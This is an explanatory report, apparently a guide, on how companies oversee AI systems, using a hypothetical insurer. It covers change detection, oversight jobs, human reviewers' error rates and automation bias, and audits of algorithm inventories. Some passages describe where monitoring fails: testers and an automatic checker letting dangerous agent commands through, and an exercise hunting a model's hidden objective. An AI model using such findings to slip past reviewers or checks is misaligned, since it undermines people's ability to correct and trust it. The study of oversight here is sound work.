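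1. Send many random prompts, three times each, with the service set to vary its answers as little as possible.
2. Keep the prompts that produced more than one answer, since these are the near-ties.
3. Send the same prompts again later. Even a small change in the model can break a tie, so that one answer becomes much more common or disappears.

The researchers tried this on 131 services from 34 providers and found suitable prompts for most of them, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also used only the answers. Like the "x" test, it shows that something has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters.

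Neither method works on the summary button, because it accepts a customer's file, not a prompt of the insurer's choice. The insurer can instead invent 200 customer histories, each with an open complaint, and summarise them every month in a test copy of the software. If 190 summaries mention the complaint in March and only 170 do in April, the fall is very unlikely to be chance. With 40 histories, the same percentage fall would be from 38 to 34, which could easily be chance.

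Such a test finds only the faults someone thought to look for. The insurer's 200 histories, for example, would not reveal that the button had begun to leave out customers' medical needs. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the model's training data, and the team without access failed.

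If the vendor offers neither notice nor logs, the insurer can still limit what staff use the button for. A summary is good enough for a call about a change of address, but staff should open the full file before they answer a complaint or refuse a claim.

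## Who does the monitoring

So far, oversight at the insurer has fallen to whoever was available. A clerk compares the claims bot's entries with the original emails, an administrator disables logins, and the head of broker service decides on renewals in addition to her ordinary job. That can work for a handful of systems, but the insurer has an estimated 299 agents, plus bots, models and embedded features, so it has to decide which of these tasks belong in somebody's job description.

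### Six jobs and their tasks

Companies haven't agreed on titles for this work. Daily Herald reports a LinkedIn estimate that a single technology role might appear under more than 40 titles. The table therefore describes each job by its tasks. "Bot manager" and "data diagnostician" are only convenient labels here, and neither has an established origin. ("Bot manager" is also a name for software that blocks unwanted automated visitors to websites, which makes job advertisements harder to count.)

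| Job | Main tasks | Example at the insurer | Who might already do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot manager | Schedules, supervises and repairs bots or agents | Gets the claims bot running again after a field moves | RPA developer |
| Data diagnostician | Traces bad outputs back to faults in the data | Finds out why some renewal prices have nearly doubled | Data analyst |
| Model validator | Tests models that other people built, before launch and at intervals | Checks the pricing model separately for young and older drivers | Actuary from another team |
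| Agent operations engineer | Maintains agents' logins, traces, alerts and shutdown controls | Cancels the broker agent's token during an incident | Software engineer |
| AI governance lead | Writes the rules, keeps the inventory and arranges approvals | Asks a new owner to confirm that she wants an agent | Privacy or compliance officer |
| Chief AI officer | Sets priorities, standards and budgets for AI | Decides on which platforms staff may build agents | Chief information officer |

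In a company of 5,000 people, one person can do several of these jobs. Reviewing alerts adds to this work and could occupy a dozen people if the insurer's agents ever reached 100,000 runs a day.

Part of the bot manager's job is negotiation. Schaefer advised companies to spread work evenly across their bot licences and to collect suggestions from the staff who work alongside the bots. Suppose the insurer has five bots that each run for four hours a day, and each licence runs one bot at a time. If the bots run one after another, they take 20 hours and need one licence. If every department wants its bot to run from 8 a.m. to noon, the insurer needs five licences. The bot manager has to find out which departments really need their results by noon.

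### Tracing a wrong price to a postcode

In April a broker calls the insurer about a client in a quiet rural area whose renewal price has risen from $390 to $715, although he has made no claims and hasn't moved. His postcode is 04210. Postcodes in this country have five digits, and some begin with zero. The data diagnostician works backwards from the price to find the cause.

1. **Reproduce the fault.** She takes the stored inputs for the quote and runs them through the same version of the pricing model. The price is $715 again, so nothing went wrong between the model and the broker.
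2. **Compare it with a good result.** Last year's inputs still produce $390. Apart from the client's age, the only difference is the postcode, which is now 4210. The model uses the first two digits to find the region, so it priced the car as if it were in region 42, a city with a lot of car theft.
3. **Follow the field back.** The customer software shows 04210. The file that carries customer details to the pricing model each night shows 4210. An update on 3 March changed that column from text to a number, which removed the leading zero.
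4. **Count the damage.** Since 3 March the insurer has issued 18,000 quotes, of which 1,800 were for postcodes that begin with zero. About 1,000 of those were too high, by an average of $160, and 800 were too low, by an average of $200.
5. **Repair the source.** The IT department restores the text format and adds a check that rejects any postcode without five digits. The actuaries correct the stored postcodes before they next refit the model, since otherwise the fault would carry over into next year's prices.

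The errors add up to $160,000 in each direction, so the average quote hasn't changed. The insurer still loses money, because clients who are quoted too much go elsewhere and those quoted too little accept. If 300 of the 800 accept, the insurer undercharges them by a total of $60,000 a year.

The stability index would have missed this fault as long as the insurer calculated it only for drivers' ages. Calculated for the first digit of the postcode, it would have triggered an alarm as soon as the insurer ran it, because the group that begins with zero fell from 10% of quotes to none. (The formula doesn't work with a share of zero, so analysts substitute a very small one. With 0.01%, this group alone adds 0.69 to the index, far above the usual threshold of 0.25.)

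### The 2017 forecast and what followed

*The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, a 2017 article in MIT Sloan Management Review by H. James Wilson, Paul Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino, made a much-repeated forecast of three new categories of work. Trainers would teach AI systems how to behave, explainers would account for the systems' results, and sustainers would keep the systems working as intended. An "empathy trainer", for example, would teach a digital assistant to respond with sympathy. The forecast drew on a study by the consultancy Accenture of more than 1,000 large companies that were already using or testing AI. A reader complained in the comments that it included no numbers.

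Daugherty and Wilson then expanded the idea into a book with 13 job titles. Fox (2018) lists them in *Will your kids be ready for these jobs*. One is "data hygienist", whose name suggests work similar to the data diagnostician's.

The forecast was more accurate about tasks than about jobs. Companies now need people to correct systems, explain their results and keep them running. But Wilson and his co-authors wrote that the jobs would require skills with "no precedents", which was wrong for at least some of the jobs. US bank supervisors had told banks in 2011 to have models checked by people who had not built them, so banks already had something close to explainers and sustainers.

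Six years after the article, the World Economic Forum's *We often hear that AI will take our jobs* (2023) still presented trainers, explainers and sustainers as jobs that were likely to grow. An earlier article on the Forum's site, *These are the 5 most impactful jobs in AI, research finds* (2019), had suggested that existing employees might fill some AI roles, such as ethicist, which is closer to what surveys later found.

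Many proposed job titles, including "empathy trainer" and "data hygienist", don't seem to have caught on. "Chief automation officer", the subject of Forrester's *Chief Automation Officers Are The Answer … But What Is The Question?*, now gets much less attention than "chief AI officer". Other titles are added to existing jobs. Digiday interviewed Dougal Martin, the "resident AI librarian" at the payroll company Deel. He is also its head of knowledge, and manages 18 writers and more than 20,000 help articles.

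Some of the clearest growth is among people who build AI. Enterprise DNA's *Data Teams Are Growing With AI, But Roles Are Shifting* reports an analysis of 3.6 million employee records by Visier, a workforce software vendor. The number of AI engineers rose by 251%, while the number of data scientists fell by 32%. Some of the data scientists may be doing the same job under a new title. The figures also don't show how much time AI engineers spend on monitoring, so they don't establish how many people companies have hired to monitor AI.

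### New posts or extra duties

Surveys of privacy professionals give a better idea of who does the governance work. In spring 2024, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries, and it published the results with Credo AI, a governance-software vendor. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) found that 77% of respondents' organisations were working on AI governance. Companies tended to give the work to existing staff first and hire managers later. Half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. AI governance was among the top five strategic priorities for 47% of organisations, but only 8% gave the same priority to setting up a team for it.

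Later figures show the same pattern. Captain Compliance's *IAPP Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* says that 36% of respondents to the association's salary survey had AI duties, and that 98% of those also had privacy duties. The survey probably exaggerates this overlap, because AI specialists with no background in privacy are unlikely to answer it.

Many of these people had other extra work too. *Privacy Governance Report 2024* (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024) found that more than 80% of privacy professionals had taken on at least one responsibility beyond privacy. Their teams may also be shrinking. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals for its 2026 report and found a median team of five people, down from eight a year earlier. The respondents may have changed between the two years, so the real fall could be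 smaller. If each member of a five-person team spends one day a week on AI, the equivalent of one full-time post moves from privacy to AI governance.

The number of chief AI officers appears to have risen much faster. IBM Institute for Business Value's *Rewiring the C-suite* (2026) surveyed 2,000 chief executives between February and April 2026 and reports that 76% of organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% in 2025. If these figures are right, half of these organisations created the post in about a year.

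The increase from 26% to 76% is hard to believe, and the two figures seem to come from different surveys. Interlake Mecalux's *26% of organizations already have a chief AI officer (CAIO)* (2026) attributes the 26% to an IBM survey with the Dubai Future Foundation. It still presented that figure as current in June, a month after IBM (2026) announced the 76%. If the two surveys reached different kinds of company, part of the increase may reflect that difference rather than new hiring.

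Chief executives may also count people who combine the title with another job, such as Mastercard's "chief AI and data officer". The title may be spreading for other reasons too. The memorandum that requires US federal agencies to list their AI also requires them to name a chief AI officer, and IBM, which sells AI, advises any company without one to "appoint one now".

The IBM study recommends giving the chief AI officer authority over priorities, standards and funding, while keeping business managers accountable for results. At the insurer, for example, the chief AI officer could refuse to pay for a fourth agent platform, but the head of broker service would still be accountable for a wrong quote.

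### Three ways to organise the work

The insurer could put its monitors in a central team, place one in each department, or let builders check their own systems and have an independent team check them again.

At Mastercard, a central team screens AI projects from every department, according to a case study in Fuelle and Sentinella's report. The team includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. It concentrates on projects that use personal data or could harm people or the company's reputation, and a council of senior leaders reviews anything that may be high-risk. Mastercard created the team in 2022 by combining its privacy and data strategy staff, who had worked together for almost five years.

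The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS relies more on people in its departments. Executives in each part of the business appoint specially trained data stewards, who help their colleagues complete AI impact assessments. Any employee can also join a group that tries to break new AI tools before their release. A central data office still sets the policies. The two case studies show that both arrangements are workable, but not which is better, because neither reports how many faults its arrangement has found.

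Tambe (2025), in *Workforce Reskilling for AI*, describes the general trade-off between a central team and specialists in each department. A central team can standardise its methods and spread its costs, but everyone else has to wait for it. Specialists can act sooner, but the company has to train more people and may end up with inconsistent practices.

Suppose the insurer has 100 systems with full entries, and each needs four reviews a year at four hours a review. That is 1,600 hours, or about one person's year. A single central specialist would do all 400 reviews and become very good at them. If 25 departments each appointed somebody for four hours a week instead, each person would do only 16 reviews a year.

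Suppose a supplier replaces the language model behind 60 agents, and each agent needs a new four-hour review. The central specialist would need six weeks to review them all. The 25 department reviewers could finish in two and a half weeks only if the agents were spread evenly among them. If 40 of the agents were in broker service, the reviewer there would need 40 weeks.

A reviewer's independence matters most when the review could delay something a manager wants. A reviewer who works for the head of broker service may hesitate to fail an agent that saves the department $1,400 a month. A central team is more independent, unless it also builds the agents it reviews.

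The 2011 bank guidance, SR 11-7, said that the people who validate a model should generally not be responsible for developing or using it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. It also said that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. An independent validator still has to understand a pricing model to find its faults, and may need the power to delay a launch to get them fixed.

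| | Central team | People in each department | Builders and an independent second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on technology, but has to learn each business | Strong on the business, uneven on technology | Builders know the system best; the second team must know enough to challenge them |
| Speed | Slow when many reviews arrive together | Fast for small changes if the work is evenly spread | Slowest, because two teams do the checking |
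| Independence | Good, unless the team also builds systems | Weak, because reviewers work for the system's owner | Strong, if the second team has its own manager and can delay a launch |

The insurer can use different arrangements for different systems. Department staff can handle short entries and routine checks, while one or two central staff maintain the inventory and the test methods. A second team is worth its cost for the pricing model and for agents that can change policies. If the only three people in the company who understand the pricing model also built it, the insurer may have to hire an outside actuary to validate it.

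### IT, personnel departments and Lattice's plan

Consultants and software vendors have also disagreed about whether agents belong with the IT department or with human resources (HR). The case for HR is based on the idea that agents do employees' work. Schaefer wrote in 2018 that bots were "more like their human counterparts than software applications". ERE's *You'll soon need a digital labor specialist and a workforce shaper* predicted that HR departments would employ somebody to audit the company's tools and look for overlap. More recently, AI Directory summarised a Financial Times report in which an Accenture executive suggested that HR may need policies on what bots can do and what data they can access.

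Lattice, a San Francisco company that sells software for managing staff performance, announced on 9 July 2024 that it would explore treating AI bots as employees in its software. Customers would be able to onboard a bot, place it on the organisation chart and manage its performance. Sarah Franklin, the chief executive, argued that companies could then hold agents accountable for meeting goals. According to SHRM, a US association for HR professionals, the announcement drew hundreds of negative comments on social media. One critic said the plan "disrespects the humanity of your real employees" and solved no real customer need. Lattice dropped the plan on 12 July, saying it had raised questions "that have no answers yet".

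Parts of the plan were sensible, but the company's inventory can already show who owns an agent and how well it works, along with technical details that staff-management software has little reason to store. The plan's weakest part was its claim about accountability. A warning or a lost bonus has no effect on a broker agent that misses a target. Only its owner can explain the failure, and only people can decide what to do about it. If a performance page attributes the failure to the agent, people may more easily forget that somebody approved its permissions.

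In Fuelle and Sentinella's survey, about 52% of respondents expected their IT department to take on more AI governance work, compared with 21% for HR. These answers are about AI in general and date from spring 2024, before most companies had agents. In the IBM study, 77% of chief executives said that leadership roles in technology and talent were converging. The study advises companies to make IT and HR jointly responsible for retraining and AI deployment.

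The insurer can divide the work by task. IT has to run the agents, because only its staff can cancel a token. HR should handle the effects on employees, such as when the broker agent takes over half of somebody's job. HR can also help with the records by sending the governance lead a weekly list of people who are leaving or changing jobs, so that she can find a new owner for an agent before the current owner goes.

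### Knowledge of the business, the technology or both

The data diagnostician needed some of an engineer's knowledge and some of an underwriter's. An engineer who looked into the postcode fault might have seen 4210 in the file without suspecting an error, while an experienced underwriter would have known that $715 was absurd for a village but might never have heard of the nightly file.

Tambe studied whether companies benefit when people who know the business also know how to work with algorithms. He calls such people "algorithmic bilinguals". The term echoes L. Rafael Reif, then president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said he wanted to educate "the bilinguals of the future".

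Tambe studied US job advertisements from 2013 to 2016. By 2016, only a third of the advertisements that asked for skills with algorithms were for IT jobs. Employers were particularly likely to ask for these skills in jobs that also required a lot of specialist knowledge. Tambe also studied the skills that workers at large public companies reported. Between 2015 and 2021, skills with algorithms spread among specialists who made decisions, and no-code tools made specialists more likely to acquire them.

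He then compared these skills with the companies' stock-market values. Investors valued a company's spending on AI and data science more highly when the relevant skills were spread among its specialists. He found no similar pattern for other technologies. His explanation is that people have to judge an algorithm's output in context. A radiologist who doesn't understand how an AI system reads scans may trust it too much or dismiss a correct warning.

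The study is good evidence that combined skills go along with more valuable AI, but it provides little direct evidence about monitoring because Tambe measured market value rather than the number of faults caught. Well-run companies may both train their specialists and make better use of AI, so the higher value could come from good management rather than the training. His data also end before ChatGPT and today's agents.

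The study also can't show how much technical knowledge is enough. Tambe writes that his data can't separate deep expertise from basic literacy. The published version, *Reskilling the Workforce for AI*, uses the term "algorithmic literacy", while the earlier draft uses "algorithmic expertise". The distinction makes a large difference to the insurer's costs, because literacy might mean a two-day course for the head of broker service, while expertise might mean years of training or a new employee.

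Alternatively, a company can have someone work between data scientists and managers. An article from MIT Sloan describes "data translators", who understand what data scientists do and apply it to business decisions. A translator costs less than training every manager, but managers then have another person to wait for, and a fault may go unexplained while the translator is away.

Combined skills can also conflict with independence. The person who knows most about both broker service and the agent is probably the assistant who built it, and she shouldn't approve it, so the insurer will have to teach somebody else. It could have its agent operations engineer answer brokers' questions by hand for a week to learn details such as how many clients have both a car and a van.

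## How well human reviewers catch errors

In many of the insurer's safeguards, a person makes the final check. An employee approves the broker agent's policy changes, a clerk compares the claims bot's entries with the original emails, and call-centre staff are supposed to open the full file before they answer a complaint. The EU's AI Act also requires companies to assign people to oversee high-risk systems. These measures depend on reviewers correcting a system's mistakes without adding their own.

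### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose the insurer starts using a system that decides whether to pay small claims. It makes 10,000 decisions a year, and 2% of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads every decision catches 60% of the 200 errors, but she also wrongly reverses 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions.

- Errors she misses: 40% of 200 = 80
- Correct decisions she reverses: 5% of 9,800 = 490
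- Errors after review: 80 + 490 = 570

Without the reviewer, the insurer would have made 200 errors. She judges about 94% of the cases correctly, but the system gets 98% right. Only 120 of her 610 reversals, about a fifth, corrected an error. If the insurer counted only those, the review would look like a success.

Since she removes 120 errors, the review breaks even if she adds 120, which is 1.2% of the correct decisions. For any reviewer, the limit is:

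Break-even false reversal rate = catch rate × error rate ÷ (1 − error rate)

If only 1% of the system's decisions were wrong, the limit would fall to 0.6%, so a better system needs a more careful reviewer. The same reviewer would be useful with a system that got more than about 7.7% of its decisions wrong.

This treats all errors as equally bad. The review may still be worthwhile if a wrong reversal only delays a payment by two days, but each error she removes must do more than about four times as much harm as each one she adds (490 ÷ 120). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a proposed framework for human oversight, also includes the risks that people introduce among those that oversight should reduce.

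### Green's case against oversight rules

Requiring human review can also make a poor system seem acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these documents expect. He cites a study in which London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States did override their risk-scoring tools, but often to detain people the tools recommended releasing. In other experiments he cites, explaining an algorithm's output didn't help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

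He then argues that the promise of review protects the people who chose the system. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about a commercial risk score but let judges consider it in sentencing if they used their discretion. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief has put the system's error rate at 96%.

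Green wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before they use it. He doesn't propose removing the reviewers or banning all algorithms. A company could gather similar evidence by testing its reviewers before a launch, just as it tests the system.

Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check when they are made, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. It applies less clearly to errors such as a quote for the wrong vehicle, because a reviewer can look up the correct vehicle.

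### Hotline workers who overruled wrong scores

The strongest counterexample is a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 using public records. For the riskiest cases, a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced some wrong scores.

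*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the workers' decisions with the scores the tool should have shown. If the workers had followed the tool, they would have treated all cases with the same displayed score alike. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of those with too low a score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

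The workers were less successful when the tool exaggerated the risk. They investigated 57% of the cases it wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, not far below the 66% for all cases with that mark.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. The workers had heard the call and could open the original records, so the fault in the tool's data didn't affect everything they saw. They also had time to look, could disagree with the tool, and had learned the job before it existed. Because the study used past decisions, it can't show which of these mattered most. Green also cites the study, but contrasts it with evidence that wrong advice makes experts' judgements worse.

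The two sides are easier to reconcile if we consider what the reviewer has to work with. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control (which a severely tired person may lack) and the intention to do the job properly. An employee who sees only "Add son to van policy, $310" does not meet the second condition. If the approval screen also shows the broker's message and both of the client's policies, she has a chance to ask which vehicle the broker meant.

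### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on this bias in which 2,784 people in the United States checked carbon emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them. Each person checked ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong.

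Participants judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule in the instructions. Recognizing that one figure was correct required knowledge of an accounting distinction, and 79% of participants rejected it.

Half of the participants had to correct any figure they rejected. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also reversed fewer correct answers. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. The extra effort could help when errors are rare, though Beck and colleagues mostly treat it as a danger. If requiring the insurer's reviewer to write a reason for each reversal cut her catch rate to 50% and her false reversals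 to 1%, she would leave 198 errors instead of 570.

Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they rejected more correct figures. Their scepticism helped in a test where over half of the answers were wrong, but it might do harm where only 2% are. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions affected people's judgement.

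*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that comes closer to supervising an agent. Each of 36 people did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing reviewers should therefore probably value knowledge of the work over familiarity with AI, and shouldn't rely on how sure the reviewers feel.

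Experience helps specialists catch errors, but even very experienced ones miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

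Such large effects may not carry over to ordinary work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online participants who had no stake in the result. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning.

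### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

All three experiments contained far more errors than a company would tolerate. Suppose an employee approves 40 of the broker agent's policy changes a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. She will see an error about every five weeks. If she spends three minutes on each change and catches 60% of the errors, she reviews for 83 hours for every error she finds.

Each correct change makes the next check seem less worthwhile. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." An employee who sees few errors also gets little practice at recognising them. When she misses one, she may never hear about it and so have no reason to think her checks are failing.

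Reviewers seem to catch fewer errors in long sessions. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one of a coding agent's routine permission requests with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people whose own files are at risk.

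### What approval and interruption rates show

Companies rely heavily on people to supervise agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use, of which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

The largest set of field data comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of the agent's work before it stops.)

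Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's later figures, reported in August, offer some support for the idea that people save their attention for larger decisions. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

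The same numbers could come from inattention. Someone who has switched off approvals has fewer pauses in which to object, so she has to interrupt even for small matters. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of the interruptions Anthropic classified, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Above all, the data don't show how many errors either group missed.

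An approval rate of 97% doesn't show how well reviewers catch errors. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but someone who clicked without reading could approve the same share.

Suppose three of the insurer's employees each supervise 40 policy changes a day. The first approves all 40 after a glance. The second lets the 34 smallest go through automatically and spends ten minutes on each of the other six. The third uses the same settings because the approval requests annoyed her, and she only glances at the six. The second and third have identical approval counts, which make both look less diligent than the first. To tell them apart, the insurer needs to know which errors each one catches.

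People may also supervise agents least on the tasks that are hardest to supervise. On Anthropic's service for software developers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic used its own model to make these classifications and couldn't see any later reviews in its customers' systems.

### Training, planted errors and shorter sessions

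Training reviewers and giving them better screens have produced modest results in studies. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given error-free suggestions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen that sets out a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

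The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors among the real cases. The company's software has to cancel any that the reviewer lets through. If the insurer plants 50 wrong policy changes in a month and the employee catches 30, her catch rate is probably between 46% and 72%. To measure false reversals, a colleague has to recheck some of the changes she rejected.

Whether planted errors make reviewers more alert is less certain. Halfway through the programming experiment, participants saw the results of their first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so practice may explain some of the rise. Any effect may also be brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people,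 and overall the visible failures made no difference to later detection. The insurer would have to try planted errors on its own staff and check that reviewers don't start to reject more correct changes.

Anthropic's test gives some support for limiting reviewers' workload. If long sessions caused the catch rate to fall from 17% to 5%, shorter ones could more than triple it. But testers would still have approved over 80% of the dangerous commands, so a break every 50 requests wouldn't make their review reliable. Sending people fewer requests would help more, as with the alerts from automated monitors.

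### Second reviewers and uncertain cases

A second reviewer can reduce errors or add to them, depending on what she reviews. Suppose both reviewers of the 10,000 claims decisions above catch 60% of errors, wrongly reverse 5% of correct decisions and judge independently. If the second rereads every decision the first accepted, and either can reverse a decision, the errors rise to 988. If she reads only the first reviewer's 610 reversals, and each takes effect only if she agrees, about 153 errors remain.

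Allegheny County's rule that a supervisor must approve some overrides works in a similar way, though nobody has measured its effect separately. In practice, two reviewers won't be fully independent. The second should see the case before she sees the first reviewer's verdict, or she may simply agree with it.

The second check can also be automatic. Anthropic's checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that the checker allowed, so adding human review to the checker would have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point. Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people out, but he points to the 11% that the checker let through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

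Finally, the insurer can have people review only the cases where the system is least certain. Suppose these are 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions and contain 140 of the 200 errors. The reviewer corrects 84 of those errors and wrongly reverses 43 correct decisions, which leaves 159 errors in total.

| Arrangement | Decisions people read | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 200 |
| One reviewer reads everything | 10,000 | 570 |
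| A second reviewer rereads what the first accepted | 19,390 | 988 |
| A second reviewer has to confirm each reversal | 10,610 | 153 |
| One reviewer reads the 1,000 least certain cases | 1,000 | 159 |

Reviewing uncertain cases gives almost the best result for a tenth of the work, but only if the system's uncertainty predicts its errors well. If the 1,000 cases contained only 50 errors, about 218 errors would remain after review, more than with no review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a company would not expect from comparing accuracy alone.

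The other 9,000 decisions, which have the system's highest confidence scores, still contain 60 errors that no reviewer will see. The insurer should have someone check a random sample of these decisions, partly to learn whether the number of errors is growing.

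## What audits and incidents show about oversight

Experiments can measure how many errors one reviewer catches, but they don't show whether a whole company's oversight works. The best evidence on that comes from audits, in which an outsider checks an organisation's records, and from official reports on failures. But auditors mostly see what an organisation shows them, and investigators study only organisations where something went wrong.

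### Trading firms after seven years of rules

Trading firms have had the most practice at oversight, because they have worked under the RTS 6 rules since January 2018. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises Britain's financial markets, checked ten firms that trade with their own money. It read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested more data and met the firms.

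Most of the firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many recorded what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. All ten had adequate checks on orders before they reached the market. Many ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit couldn't leave the firm. The firms' self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018, although some left out whole requirements, such as those on outsourced IT.

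The weaknesses had more to do with staff knowledge and workload. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge how they traded. Some firms that bought algorithms had a limited understanding of how the supplier had developed them, and relied on the supplier's own simulation tests. In some cases, a few employees had to investigate a large number of alerts about possible market abuse.

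The insurer would find it harder than a trading firm to keep a complete list. A trading firm must be able to identify the algorithm behind every order, and its orders pass through a few gateways, so an unlisted algorithm can't easily trade for long. An unlisted agent at the insurer can email brokers for months without passing through a similar gateway.

The FCA's review shows that firms can keep good records, but not how much those records help. It mostly uses words such as "most" and "some" instead of numbers, and it doesn't describe a search for algorithms that firms had left off their lists. It also doesn't measure losses avoided or compare these firms with firms outside the rules.

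### Federal lists checked against their instructions

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 civilian agencies, 20 of which had reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses of AI. The agencies marked only 228 of these as in use, and for 346 they didn't say what stage the project had reached.

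Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. Nine agencies together listed 277 research projects that the instructions excluded. The State Department later removed 15 entries because they weren't AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave one project's stage as "FDA approved", which was not one of the options.

The other five agencies had filled in everything, but they listed only 19 uses in total. The Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, listed four. Comparing the inventories with the official instructions, as GAO did, can reveal an empty field but not an unlisted system.

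An agency with no AI inventory could be left out when GAO called for corrections. The Small Business Administration (SBA) told GAO in 2023 that it had no uses of AI, so it was not among the 15 agencies that GAO told to correct their inventories. GAO (2026) found that SBA did not publish its first inventory until March 2026, although the requirement had been in development since 2020. Officials couldn't explain the delay because they lacked documents and the staff responsible had changed. Between 2021 and 2023, officials had believed that SBA had nothing to report, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

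Agencies have been slow to correct their AI inventories, or at least to show that they have. In April 2026 the web page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) still listed all 15 recommendations about inventories as open. GAO had found gaps in the newer inventories that Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs sent. The Environmental Protection Agency said it had updated its inventory but didn't provide a copy. GAO's latest notes on these recommendations date from 2024, so some agencies may have fixed their inventories since then.

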